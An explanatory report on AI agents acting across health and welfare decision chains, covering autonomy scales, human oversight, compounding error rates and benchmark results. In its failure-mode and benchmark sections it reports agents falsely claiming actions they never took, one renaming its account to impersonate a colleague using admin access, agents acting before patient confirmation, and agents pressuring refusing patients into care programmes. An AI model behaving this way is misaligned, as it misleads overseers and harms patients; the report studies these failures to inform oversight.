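# AI agents in health and welfare decisions: the risks of acting across a whole decision chain, and what oversight would require

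## From tools that advise to systems that act

An AI agent is software, usually built around a large language model, that works towards a goal over several steps and uses other software to act. In health care and social welfare, agents are beginning to take on linked parts of a decision about a person: collecting the records, judging the case, and issuing a prescription or setting a level of support. Older clinical software informed doctors but left them to decide what to do next. Dinc and Ardic (2026), in *Medical AI Agents for Clinical Decision Support*, trace its history from expert rules that produced alerts to machine-learning models that produced risk scores.

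### One prescription, two systems

Suppose a patient whose medication list includes warfarin, a blood thinner, gets an infection. Some antibiotics strengthen warfarin's effect and can cause bleeding. In a clinic with an ordinary interaction checker, the doctor examines the patient, picks an antibiotic and types the order. The software compares the new drug with the medication list, finds a conflict and displays a warning, but takes no further action. The doctor may switch drugs, keep the order and arrange extra blood tests, or dismiss the warning because the patient stopped taking warfarin months ago and the list was never updated.

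An AI agent could instead handle the same patient's request from start to finish. The patient types the symptoms into an app. The system opens the record, finds the warfarin, asks about allergies and other medicines, chooses an antibiotic and a dose, and sends the prescription to the pharmacy. It also runs the interaction check, but uses the result in its next step without a clinician seeing it. If the medication list is wrong, correcting it depends on the system asking the right question. A pharmacist may still query the prescription, but may have little more than the order to go on.

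The interaction checker is an *advisory tool*, software that gives a person a score, answer or recommendation but takes no action itself. The prescribing system is an *agentic system*, an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps, choosing its next step and acting through other software. Much of the automation in welfare offices is of a third kind, *rule-based automation*, which carries out fixed rules without choosing its own steps.

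Other sources draw these lines differently. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, surveyed the research and found no standard meaning for "agent"; among leading developers, OpenAI emphasizes the independent completion of tasks, while Anthropic emphasizes a language model's control over its own process and tools. The OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* reserves the term "agentic AI" for several coordinated agents that work over long periods. *Mind the Gap* (2026) compares eleven regulatory and industry frameworks and finds a persistent gap between their definitions and the technology.

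For *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now*, Aránguiz Dias, Jafari and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 developers, clinicians and researchers in the United States between August and December 2025. The interviewees used "agentic" in different ways. Developers meant systems that can plan, remember and use other software, while clinicians and the people who install these systems meant the more modest automation of a workflow with set steps. One interviewee would not call most current products "agentic" because they do only one task well. A hospital that buys an "agent" could therefore be getting something close to either system in the warfarin example, so it has to ask what the software can do without a person.

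### How a language-model agent works

A large language model by itself only produces text. Developers turn it into an agent by connecting it to other software, such as a database, a calculator or a prescribing system. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, calls this "scaffolding" in its Tech Futures report on agentic AI.

The agent then runs in a loop. Someone sets a goal, such as treating a patient's infection safely, and the model produces a plan that breaks it into smaller tasks. For the first task, the model writes a request in a set format, perhaps for the patient's current medicines. The surrounding program carries out the request and returns the result as more text. The model uses that result and everything before it to produce the next step, which may be another request, a question to the patient, a change of plan or a final action. A memory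 store carries facts from one step, or one visit, to the next. Dinc and Ardic sort these parts into planning, action, memory and reflection, by which they mean the checks a system runs on its own work, such as looking for missing test results.

Nobody specifies an agent's steps in advance. This lets it deal with a scanned letter or an odd answer that no programmer foresaw, but it also creates much of the risk. According to the ICO, agents can inherit the faults of language models, including invented facts and confident wrong answers, and finding out why an agent acted as it did may take an intensive search of its logs. Results can also vary from one run to the next. A professor of medicine told Aránguiz Dias and colleagues that when he experimented with asking several linked agents which clinical trials a patient could join, the same question about the same patient sometimes returned four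 trials and sometimes none.

Rule-based automation follows a path fixed by its programmers. For example, the software pays a set amount if a claimant's income is below a threshold and the household includes two children. The same facts always give the same answer, so an auditor can read the rule and predict the result, but a wrong rule gives a wrong answer to everyone it covers. Rules also fail in situations their writers never considered. Lassiter and Bent report this limit for "reactive" agents, an older computer science design that pairs each condition with an action.

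A single service can combine a language model with a fixed formula. The model might extract the income figure from a payslip, and the formula might then use it to calculate the award.

### The benefits chain and the care chain

A *decision chain* is the series of steps from a person's request to its effect on their care or income, where each step uses the results of earlier ones. The nine steps below are a simplified model of a benefits case. Real schemes merge some steps, repeat others and vary the order.

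1. Application: a person asks for support and describes their circumstances.
2. Identity check: the agency confirms who the person is.
3. Evidence gathering: the agency collects payslips, medical reports and the like.
4. Data matching: the agency compares the claim with records that other bodies hold, such as tax data.
5. Extraction of facts: staff or software turn the documents into entries such as monthly income or household size.
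6. Eligibility: the agency decides whether the person qualifies.
7. Amount: the agency sets the payment or the level of support.
8. Payment or notice: the money goes out, or a letter of refusal does.
9. Later review: the agency checks the case again and may change, stop or reclaim the benefit.

The care chain, a model of the same sort, has seven steps.

1. Intake: the patient describes the problem.
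2. Record retrieval: the clinic brings up the history, medicines and test results.
3. Assessment: a clinician or a system judges what is wrong and how urgent it is.
4. Choice of treatment.
5. Order or prescription: the choice becomes an instruction to a pharmacy, laboratory or ward.
6. Coverage approval: an insurer or public payer agrees, or declines, to pay.
7. Follow-up: someone checks whether the treatment worked and did no harm.

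An *adverse decision* refuses, reduces, delays or ends care or a benefit. It can arise at steps that people don't usually think of as decisions. A failed identity check can end a claim before anyone has considered eligibility, and a misread payslip can determine the amount of a benefit two steps before the agency formally sets it.

The chains also run across departments and organisations. One person interviewed by Aránguiz Dias and colleagues gave the example of ordering a wheelchair, which involves nurses, doctors and administrators passing forms between them. The order also depends on insurance checks, equipment availability and the patient's discharge plan, so an agent that fills in the forms has done only part of the job. *Agentic AI Governance and Lifecycle Management in Healthcare* (Prakash, Lind and Sisodia, 2026) gives an example from management, where an eligibility check can set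 off a claims process that extends into the insurer's control of treatment use and the patient's experience of care.

### Independence and scope

How independently software works is separate from how much it can do. A fixed formula can do only one thing, yet it can take a benefits case from declared income to payment with nobody involved. Fixed rules can have large consequences, as with the Australian aged care algorithm, which sets older people's level of support. A hospital, by contrast, can limit a very capable agent to drafting letters for a doctor to sign.

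*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines an agent's autonomy as how far its design lets it operate without its user, and argues that developers choose that level deliberately, whatever the agent's capability. It compares an agent that has only a calculator but runs in the background all day without supervision with one that has many tools but asks for feedback before it continues. The calculator agent has more autonomy, even though it has far less power to change anything.

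Their scale has five levels, each named after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) adopts these levels and traces such scales back to Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for the remote control of undersea vehicles. A UK cross-regulatory scale, as Digital Watch's *The future of agentic AI* summarises it, runs from "tool" through "assistant", "operator" and "collaborator" to "autonomous actor", with most present deployments at the assistant or operator level. These scales suit agents better than formulas. A benefits formula would rank as a tool, the lowest UK level, because it has no initiative or memory. But it can also handle a bounded task from end to end, which is how the UK scale describes an operator. Ranking systems by sophistication alone would put that formula among the least worrying,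 although it may decide thousands of people's incomes.

### Where the person stands

People can approve each decision, watch the system and intervene, or review its work afterwards. If the person does nothing, a system that needs approval does not act, while under the other two arrangements it goes ahead.

When a person *approves each decision*, the system prepares the prescription or the award, then waits at an *approval point* until someone agrees. When a person *watches and can intervene*, the action goes ahead unless they stop it, so the safeguard depends on someone noticing the problem in time. When a person *reviews afterwards*, the action has already taken effect. The reviewer may check every case, a sample, or only those that drew complaints, and can correct the record but cannot always undo the harm. The *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023) describes a similar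 range, from software that needs a user's confirmation before it acts, through software whose automatic decisions the user can later correct, to software that operates with the human "out of the loop".

Organisations can mix these positions along one chain. In Dinc and Ardic's example, an agent that monitors patients after surgery may fetch laboratory results and assess trends on its own, but it must consult a clinician before it changes a dose or orders a scan. Feng and colleagues' "approver" is also a mixture, because the agent seeks agreement only in specified risky situations and otherwise carries on.

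Some designs also rely on *escalation*, in which the system hands a case to a person because it is uncertain or a rule requires it. *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), a paper on human oversight from the European Data Protection Supervisor, describes a welfare system that finds income records that conflict with what the claimant declared. Such a system should alert an official and, where necessary, hand over the case. The paper warns against assuming that this will happen, because a system can register high uncertainty and still continue if its designers gave it no explicit way to hand over.

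People may also approve a tool's recommendations with little scrutiny. In 2017 Durham Constabulary, an English police force, introduced a tool that rated suspects' risk of reoffending as low, moderate or high. Officers kept the final say on custody or rehabilitation, but the EDPS reports that they frequently followed the rating. The paper borrows the term "quasi-automation" for this, and advises organisations whose staff rely heavily on recommendations to treat the system as if it made the decisions alone. An advisory tool can therefore come to decide cases without any change to its code, though unlike an agentic system, it still needs a person to carry out the decision.

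### What changes when software acts

A doctor who prescribes from a chart has at least glanced at the medication list, but an agentic system can pass that list from retrieval to assessment to prescription without anyone looking at it. The intermediate results still exist, and Dinc and Ardic want systems to log the guidelines they consulted, the options they rejected and when human review began. Such a log helps later investigations, but it protects the patient being treated only if someone reads it in time, which logging alone does not ensure.

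An agent's actions can also take effect before anyone reviews them. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority warned of unauthorised or erroneous actions by agents when the country launched its governance framework for agentic AI in January 2026. Computer Weekly reported that such agents can update databases or process payments without direct human intervention. A person can ignore a wrong recommendation, but by the time a reviewer finds a wrong payment or prescription, the claimant may have spent the money or the patient may have taken the tablets. An agent's sequence of actions can last hours or days, so later steps may already depend on the mistake.

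It can also be unclear who is responsible for the result. The warfarin prescription could involve the company that trained the model, the firm that built the prescribing service, the clinic that bought it, the insurer and the pharmacy. The ICO lists as a new risk the difficulty of deciding who in this supply chain is a controller (the body that decides how and why to use personal data) and who is a processor acting on its behalf. Prakash and colleagues warn that when departments in a health system bring in agents separately, they can end up with duplicates, unclear ownership and access permissions that remain after they are needed. Aránguiz Dias and colleagues heard that developers deflect blame by calling their product a mere tool, the organisations that deploy it point to the vendor's promises, and clinicians carry the liability either way.

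Dinc and Ardic say that accountability stays with the clinician, who has the authority to accept, modify or reject what the agent recommends. This is workable when a clinician approves each decision. But if a prescription goes out before any clinician has seen it, the clinician would be accountable for a decision they had no chance to modify or reject.

Agents with this much freedom are still rare. Nearly everyone Aránguiz Dias and colleagues interviewed said that systems in clinical use still worked under human oversight. Utah's prescribing pilots were designed to test that limit. In welfare, much is still being planned. According to the ICO, the UK government is exploring the use of agents in some public services by 2027, beginning with employment support. Most of the evidence on automated benefits therefore concerns rule-based automation. That evidence applies well to unread results, early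 effects and scattered responsibility, which don't depend on how the software reaches its answer. It is much less useful for understanding how an agent goes wrong when it picks its own steps.

The evidence on both kinds of system supports different conclusions depending on its source. Calculations show how quickly errors could mount under stated assumptions, but not whether those assumptions hold. Tests on simulated patients and records measure what a system does in conditions the testers chose. Experiments on human reviewers measure how many machine errors people catch in a set task, which may differ from their normal caseload. Records of deployed systems describe real cases, but the operator often decides what to count. Inquiries and court cases can reconstruct a failure in detail but rarely establish how common it is. Interviews and programme documents give an organisation's own account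 of its practice, and the law sets out what people can demand of the organisation.

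## How errors build up across a chain of decisions

Suppose that each of the nine steps in the benefits chain gives the right result for 98% of claims, and that a mistake at one step doesn't change the chance of a mistake at another. The chance that a claim gets through the first two steps correctly is then 0.98 × 0.98, or about 96%. The chance that it gets through all nine correctly is 0.98⁹, or about 83%, so roughly one claim in six contains at least one mistake. In general, if each of *n* steps is right with probability *p* and errors are independent, the whole chain is right with probability *p*ⁿ.

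The 98% figure is only an illustration. Measuring how reliable agents are requires tests on simulated patients and claims. The calculation is the same for agents, rule-based automation and human clerks.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, rearrange the formula to find how many steps a chain can have before its chance of being fully right drops to a chosen level *s*. The answer is ln(*s*)/ln(*p*), where *p* is the accuracy of each step. At 98% accuracy per step, the chance falls to one half after about 34 steps, and at 99% after about 69, so halving the error rate roughly doubles the number of steps. For a nine-step chain to be fully right for 99 claims in 100, each step has to be right about 99.9% of the time.

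### What a check adds

The *catch rate*, *c*, is the share of the system's errors that a check finds and corrects. With a check at every step, each step's remaining error rate is (1 − *p*)(1 − *c*), and the probability that the whole chain is right is [1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *c*)]ⁿ. If *c* is 60%, the 2% error rate falls to 0.8%, and the probability that the nine-step chain is right rises from 83% to about 93%.

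| Accuracy of each step | Nine steps, no checks | Nine steps, each with a 60% catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 39% | 69% |
| 95% | 63% | 83% |
| 98% | 83% | 93% |
| 99% | 91% | 96% |
| 99.9% | 99.1% | 99.6% |

Checking fewer steps can be much less effective. An official who approves only the payment, and looks only for mistakes made at that step, raises the share of claims handled correctly from 83% to 84%. A single reviewer at the end would have to catch 60% of all wrong claims, wherever the mistake began, to match the nine separate checks. The reviewer would need to recheck the payslips and the data match, and some of the early steps may already have had effects by then.

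The formula also leaves out the errors that reviewers introduce. If the reviewers at each step catch 60% of errors but wrongly change one right result in every hundred, the chain is right about 85% of the time instead of 93%. Right results greatly outnumber wrong ones, so even a low rate of bad corrections cancels most of the benefit of review. The 60% figure is an assumption, but experiments on human reviewers have produced measured values.

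### Harmless errors and repairs

The formula *p*ⁿ treats every mistake as a failure, so it often gives too pessimistic an estimate. If software misreads a monthly income of £1,410 as £1,401 and the award is the same for anyone under £1,500, the claimant loses nothing. If half of all mistakes are harmless in this way, about 91% of claims in the nine-step example will have no harmful mistakes.

Mistakes can also cancel out. *ClinLens* (2026) tested agents on analysing patients' records over time, and 111 of 1,260 submissions gave a correct answer after invalid steps. The same faulty step may change the answer in the next case, so an organisation that checks only final answers will overrate its system.

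Later steps can also repair earlier mistakes. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) models each case as clean, contaminated or irreversibly failed. At each step, a clean case has a 3% chance of becoming contaminated, and a contaminated case has a 5% chance of failing irreversibly. Without repair, about 10% of cases avoid irreversible failure over 100 steps. If each step also has a 25% chance of cleaning up a contaminated case, about 60% do. Over nine steps with the same probabilities, repair raises the share of cases that end clean from 76% to 89%. These probabilities are illustrative, and the benefit of repair depends on whether agents notice and fix their mistakes.

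Wang and colleagues used a language model to trace the origin of the error in 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems, mostly on question-answering and programming tasks. The error typically entered about a fifth of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. When an agent did change course, it usually changed its next action but kept the false belief behind it. The sample contains only failures, so it can't show how often agents spot a contradiction and go on to succeed. The study also didn't have people check the language model's annotations.

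An uncorrected mistake may make further mistakes more likely. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words with numbers attached and asked them to keep a running total as new words arrived. They then planted wrong totals in the history of earlier turns. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the models were at later turns, and larger models had the same problem. Models that reason at length before answering did not show the effect, so it may matter less for agents built on them. The task was also much simpler than handling a claim.

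*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) reports a system that completed a Towers of Hanoi puzzle, in which a player moves disks between pegs, without a mistake. A single agent with 98% accuracy per step would almost certainly have failed. But every move in that puzzle has a known right answer, so the error rate is far easier to measure and control than in a disability assessment.

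Researchers have not settled whether the risk of failure changes as a task goes on. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that it stays constant, which gives each agent a half-life measured in the time a human would need for the task. He later concluded that the risk declines. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that the usual data, success rates for tasks of different lengths, cannot establish a decline, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same curve even if the risk within every task is constant or rising. Zhao then used repeated runs of software tasks from METR, an organisation that measures how long a task agents can complete. In an older data release, the runs suggested a rising risk for five leading models, under assumptions that the data can't verify. In the newer release, the result depended on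 how METR had obtained the human times. The constant *p* in the calculation is therefore a simplifying assumption.

### When the same people get the errors

The formula *p*ⁿ, which gives the chance that all *n* steps are right when each has accuracy *p*, assumes that errors at different steps are unrelated. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) gives a formula that doesn't need this assumption. It multiplies the chance that the first step is right by the chance that the second is right *given that the first was*, and so on down the chain. *p*ⁿ is correct when each of these conditional chances equals the step's ordinary accuracy.

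In the nine-step example, dependence between steps can change the result a good deal. If each step is wrong for 2% of claims, the share of claims with at least one mistake ranges from 2%, when all the mistakes fall on the same claims, to 18%, when no claim has more than one. The chain therefore makes no mistakes on between 82% and 98% of claims, and the formula's 83% is near the bottom of that range.

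The 98% result looks better on average but may be worse for the people affected. Suppose the other 2% are people with irregular pay from several employers, whose income the system always misreads. Their chance of a correct decision is close to zero, far below *p*ⁿ, and applying again gives them the same wrong answer.

Evidence from software tasks suggests that agents' errors cluster by case. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) used METR's data to compare repeated runs of the same AI on the same task. In 83% of these sets of runs, either every run succeeded or every run failed. Their baseline model, which assumes that runs are independent and that a task's difficulty depends only on its length, predicted about 60%. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) reports a similar pattern for a small coding model, which solved 10 of 128 tasks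 in all eight runs, 83 in none, and the other 35 in only some. Neither study tested different people in similar circumstances, but a model that keeps failing on one payslip will probably struggle with others like it.

This limits the value of asking the same model several times and taking the majority answer. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) proposes this design and treats errors as independent in its main calculation, on the grounds that each run uses a different random seed. Different seeds help with mistakes that vary between runs but do little for a fault that the model repeats almost every time.

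Errors that repeatedly fall on the same people also raise a fairness objection. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) mathematically defines "outcome homogenization", in which the same individuals are failed by every system they deal with. *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023) cites Creel and Hellman's argument that exclusion on this scale is unfair to people even when overall accuracy is high. If each system fails 2% of claimants, the average error rate doesn't show whether they are different people each time or the same people, who then have no alternative.

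### Weak steps and weak checks

Steps in a real chain are not equally reliable, and a good average across them can hide a weak one. If eight steps are right 99% of the time and one is right 80% of the time, the chain is right about 74% of the time. Perfecting the eight good steps would raise that only to 80%. *ClinLens* reports an extreme case in which 89.0% of 1,010 records passed the checks up to and including the choice of patient, but only 5.8% also passed the next check, on choosing the right episode of care.

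Testing each component separately can also overestimate *p* for the working chain. Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues argue in *Beyond Component Testing* (2026) that agents often fail in the connections between planning, memory, tools and users. An extraction tool might read payslips accurately and an eligibility tool might apply the rules accurately, but the claim will still go wrong if the first supplies weekly income and the second expects monthly income.

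A second AI system is a cheap way to check the first. Two checks that each catch 60% of errors will together catch 84% if they miss errors independently, but only 60% if they miss the same ones. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measured this overlap among ten language models acting as judges and found an average correlation of 0.21 between their errors. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) applies a standard correction for correlated observations to repeated attempts by a model. The correction divides the number of observations by 1 + (*n* − 1)ρ, where ρ is the correlation. For the ten judges, that is 10 divided by 2.89, so they provided about as much information as 3.5 independent judges.

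Buying the checker from another company may not solve this. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a different kind of AI judge. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 forecasting questions. Part of that overlap comes from the questions, since an event that nobody could foresee makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction. The correlations are therefore a poor estimate of how much errors would overlap when models check a prescription or an income calculation, where the evidence is already available.

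*A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) applies the chain formula to AI evaluators and recommends using at most three evaluation stages in sequence. Its error rates and correlations are approximations, and it describes the resulting limits as preliminary. Still, a checking stage that rewrites what it receives can introduce errors of its own.

### How chains go wrong

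*Safety, Hallucination, and Failure Modes in Agentic Health AI* (Revesai and Mushiri, 2026) sorts failures into seven categories: reasoning, invented facts, misuse of tools, memory, automation bias, attacks or unfamiliar data, and unequal treatment. This literature review is a preprint that has not been peer-reviewed, and it gives two different end dates for its search. Its categories mostly identify which part of a system failed, while the failure modes below are organized by what happens to the patient's or claimant's case. Most of them can also occur in rule-based automation. The health and welfare examples are invented unless a source is named.

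When a wrong fact enters the record, later steps reuse it. For example, an agent summarising a letter might write that a patient is allergic to penicillin when the letter said that her mother was. Later prescribers would avoid penicillin, and each new note that repeated the allergy would make it look better established. Wang and colleagues recommend storing facts with their source and uncertainty, because a summary can turn "not checked" into "verified". An agent can also make false entries about its own work. In *PatientAgentBench* (2026), a test of agents that deal directly with patients, some weaker agents claimed to have completed actions that they never carried out. If the record wrongly shows a referral as sent, nobody has a reason to send it. A chain with many inputs, such as Australian aged care with its 11 combined assessment tools, has more places where a wrong entry can occur.

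*Missing evidence is treated as ineligibility.* A claimant's medical report fails to upload, so the extraction step leaves a field empty. The eligibility step reads the empty field as "no condition", and the agency refuses the claim without anyone considering the illness. A system that recorded "not received" separately from "no" could request the report again.

*A measurable target replaces the real aim.* An agency wants people to get the right amount promptly, but scores its system on the share of claims closed within ten days. Refusing an incomplete claim closes it faster than asking for the missing payslip, so the score can improve while decisions get worse. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a related problem, in which systems that learn from rewards can exploit a badly specified objective in unsafe ways.

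*The system fails to escalate.* A patient tells a triage agent that she has heartburn, then mentions pain in her left arm. The agent attributes the arm pain to an old injury in her notes and books a routine appointment when it should have called a nurse. Sometimes the system escalates a case to the wrong person, and the reviewer who could have caught the error never sees it. *EAIR* (2026) tested groups of agents on office tasks, and in 149 of 240 episodes the workflow bypassed the reviewer who had the relevant policy.

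*Performance drifts after a model or policy change.* An agent may keep applying an old income limit from its stored guidance after the government raises it, or a vendor may update its model and make it worse at reading handwritten forms. If extraction accuracy drops from 98% to 90% and the other eight steps stay the same, the accuracy of the whole chain falls from 83% to about 77%. There is little research on this. Of the 262 papers that Mirto and colleagues reviewed, only 14 dealt mainly with whether a system's performance stays valid over time.

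*One agency's error spreads to others.* A tax office attaches a stranger's earnings to a claimant's file. The benefits agency finds the earnings through data matching and stops her payments, and the housing office ends her rent support because she no longer receives the benefit. The three records appear to confirm each other, but they all depend on one wrong entry. Correcting that entry at the tax office doesn't automatically restore her rent support.

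*The system acts outside its authorised scope.* Wang and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, for the location of some files. It used its administrator access to rename its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else and waited 81 turns for a reply. The software allowed the change, but the task didn't call for it. In welfare, an agent asked to collect a missing payslip might fill in the income itself so that the claim passes validation. *PatientAgentBench* found less dramatic cases, such as agents that put patients who had asked for a phone appointment in a queue for a video call. Even the stronger agents sometimes acted before the patient confirmed.

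Outsiders can also manipulate agents. Qi and colleagues consider this more dangerous than manipulating a chatbot because a manipulated agent can take harmful actions. Anyone who gains unauthorised access to an agent may be able to reach all the records and systems it has permission to use.

### Why rare errors are hard to see

Suppose a hospital reviews 300 randomly chosen prescriptions from its agent and finds no errors. The true error rate could still be as high as 1%. If the rate is *e*, the chance of seeing no errors in *N* cases is (1 − *e*)ᴺ, which falls to 5% when *e* is about 3/*N*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. So when a review of *N* cases finds no errors, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is about 3/*N*.

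Reviewers have to check many cases to find a rare error. If a system gets 1 in 1,000 decisions wrong, they need to check about 3,000 cases for a 95% chance of seeing the error at least once. If they review a 10% sample, the system has to make 30,000 decisions before they have checked 3,000. An agency that decides 500 claims a month would take five years to make 30,000 decisions, and about 30 people would receive a wrong decision in that time.

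These figures assume that reviewers recognise every error they see. If they catch only 60% of errors, they would need to review about 5,000 cases, which at a 10% sample means 50,000 decisions. The upper bound on the error rate after a review that finds no errors also rises, from 3/*N* to 5/*N*.

A clean sample is even less reassuring when errors cluster in one group. If a sample of 3,000 claimants contains no errors, the upper bound on the error rate is 0.1% for claimants as a whole. But if 2% of claimants have irregular pay, the sample includes only about 60 of them, and the upper bound for that group is 5%. An agency that suspects errors in that group has to sample it more heavily.

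Related cases also add less information than independent ones. Suppose the 3,000 cases come from 300 offices, ten from each, and errors within an office have a correlation of 0.2. With the correction used for the AI judges, the cases are equivalent to about 1,070 independent ones, and the upper bound rises from 0.1% to nearly 0.3%.

Complaints can reveal some of what sampling misses, but people who receive too much money seldom complain, and a patient may not know that they should have had a follow-up appointment. A long review also depends on the system staying the same throughout. If the vendor replaces the model after 20,000 decisions, the clean cases from before the change provide little evidence about the new version, and the agency has to start counting again.

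## What tests on simulated patients, records and claims show

The chain calculations assumed that each step was right 98% of the time. Researchers can replace assumptions like this with measurements from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare systems on the same work. The results below come from language models and agents built on them, so they provide little evidence about rule-based automation.

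Some benchmarks score a single answer, such as a diagnosis. Others score a whole sequence of actions and fail the system if it skips a required step, which is closer to what a decision chain requires.

### Working in a simulated record system

MedAgentBench (Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tests agents in a simulated hospital record system. Two internal-medicine physicians wrote its 300 tasks, which include looking up laboratory values, recording observations and ordering medicines. *Medmarks* (2026), a suite of medical benchmarks, describes a second version that gave agents better instructions, a calculator and a memory that adds guidance after each failure. *Same Patient, Different Order* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4.1 reached 91% with these changes.

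The 91% is less reassuring than it looks, because most of the original tasks need only one action. The benchmark also never carries out the agent's orders. It checks that the request is in a readable format, returns a success message, and grades the transcript. When Bellibatlu and colleagues sent agents' requests to the actual record server, the server rejected those addressed to one of the destinations the agents had used.

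*PhysicianBench* (Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues, 2026) tested longer tasks and carried out the agents' orders. Its 100 tasks are adapted from real consultations between primary care doctors and specialists, and use de-identified patient records. A task takes 27 requests to the record system on average, and the agent must complete all of it to pass. Programs check whether the right orders are in the record afterwards, while a language model grades much of the reasoning and documentation. GPT-5.5 did best of the 12 models, completing 46.3% of tasks on a single attempt. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 31.7%, and the best open-source model 18.7%.

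About half of the failed checks concerned clinical reasoning. In a closer comparison of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.6, the agents rarely reached outright wrong conclusions. They more often left out a detail such as a dose, a monitoring plan or a safety warning. When they failed to act correctly, the most common reason was that they had written the right order in their notes but never placed it.

*HealthAgentBench* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models. Its 75 tasks include correcting X-ray reports, interpreting CT scans and finding errors in a patient database. Six agents had one attempt at each task and were scored on their final output. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 57.3%, and GPT-6 Astra and Claude Sonnet 5.5 each passed 50.7%, a difference of only five tasks. Many tasks require several correct answers to pass, and scans were especially difficult. The scores are therefore a poor guide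 to how often an agent would prescribe correctly, and comparing them with the PhysicianBench scores wouldn't measure progress between models.

### Conversations with patients and insurers

A written case description contains the facts needed for a diagnosis, but a patient may mention them only if asked. In AgentClinic, a 2024 benchmark, models had to question a simulated patient, and their diagnostic accuracy fell to as little as a tenth of their score on the same kind of problem in static form. Those models are now old, so the results don't show how large the drop would be for current ones.

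Chen, Metelski and colleagues (2026), in *χ-Bench*, combined conversations with paperwork. The team came from Actava AI, a company, and several universities and health systems. Its 75 tasks cover three kinds of work in American health care:

- preparing requests for *prior authorization*, an insurer's or public payer's approval of a treatment before it is given;
- reviewing such requests for the insurer;
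- care management, in which a nurse contacts a patient, assesses their needs and writes a care plan.

The agents worked in a simulator of 20 health care applications, with a handbook of 1,290 documents. To pass a task, an agent had to bring the case to the correct end state and pass a check by a language-model judge. The best of 30 combinations of model and agent software, which used Claude Opus 4.6, passed 28.0% of tasks with one attempt at each. GPT-5.5 passed 32% of the insurer reviews but only 1.3% of the care management tasks, where the main difficulty was handling the conversation.

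Some agents also pressured patients into joining care programmes. In 337 of the 5,886 failed runs, the agent kept rewording and expanding its offer until a patient who had first refused said yes. A test that counted only completed enrolments would have scored these runs as successes.

The pass rates depend partly on which language model grades the work. The best combination's score fell from 28.0% to 21.8% when a different model graded it. There is also no strong human baseline, so it isn't clear how many of the tasks experienced staff would pass under the same rules. χ-Bench and PhysicianBench both tested models older than GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5, so their scores probably understate what the best agents can do now.

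### Succeeding on every attempt

An agent that handles a case correctly once may fail when given the same case again. Researchers measure this consistency with pass^*k*, the share of tasks that an agent completes on all *k* attempts. It differs from pass@*k*, the share completed at least once in *k* attempts, which rises with more attempts while pass^*k* falls.

The chain formula also applies to repeated attempts at a whole task. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability *p*, all *k* attempts succeed with probability *p*ᵏ. A system that succeeds 90% of the time therefore has about a 43% chance (0.9⁸) of succeeding eight times in a row. To have a 90% chance of eight successes, it would need a success rate of about 98.7% per attempt.

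The measure comes from τ-bench, a 2024 test of customer service agents. According to *Beyond pass@1* (2026), GPT-4o succeeded on 61% of the test's retail tasks in one attempt and on 25% in all eight attempts. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) ran newer models 20 times on each of 507 business tasks, none in health care. The table compares the results with the *p*ᵏ expected if attempts were independent and every task were equally hard.

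| Test and model | One attempt | Every attempt | Prediction from *p*ᵏ |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench retail, GPT-4o (*Beyond pass@1*) | 61% | 25% of tasks, 8 attempts | 2% |
| PhysicianBench, GPT-5.5 (Liu and colleagues) | 46% | 28%, 3 attempts | 10% |
| χ-Bench, Claude Opus 4.6 (Chen and colleagues) | 28% | 19%, 3 attempts | 2% |
| Business tasks, GPT-5.2 (*One Success Isn't Reliability*) | 46% | 12%, 20 attempts | under 0.01% |
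| Business tasks, GPT-6 Astra (*One Success Isn't Reliability*) | 58% | 47%, 20 attempts | under 0.01% |

Every system did much better than the prediction because tasks aren't equally hard. An agent gets some right nearly every time and others almost never, which fits the clustering of errors by case in METR's software tests. GPT-6 Astra is much more consistent than GPT-5.2. Its single-attempt score is only 12 points higher, but it succeeds on all 20 attempts about four times as often. Kimi K3 is inconsistent, succeeding at least once on 94% of the same tasks but on every attempt on only 18%.

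The 20-attempt figures are estimated from each task's success rate, so a task with 19 successes still adds to the score. GPT-5.2 actually succeeded in all 20 runs on 44 of the 507 tasks, or 8.7%.

This difference affects how an organisation can divide work between an agent and its staff. If the agent always fails on the same kind of case, the organisation can send those cases to a person, provided it can recognise them. It cannot do this if the agent sometimes fails and sometimes succeeds on the same case.

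An agent can also be consistently wrong. *CliniCARE-Bench* (2026), which tests clinical verdicts, separates cases where repeated runs all give the right verdict from cases where they all give the same wrong one. A hospital that checked only whether its agent gave the same answer twice would judge the agent reliable in both.

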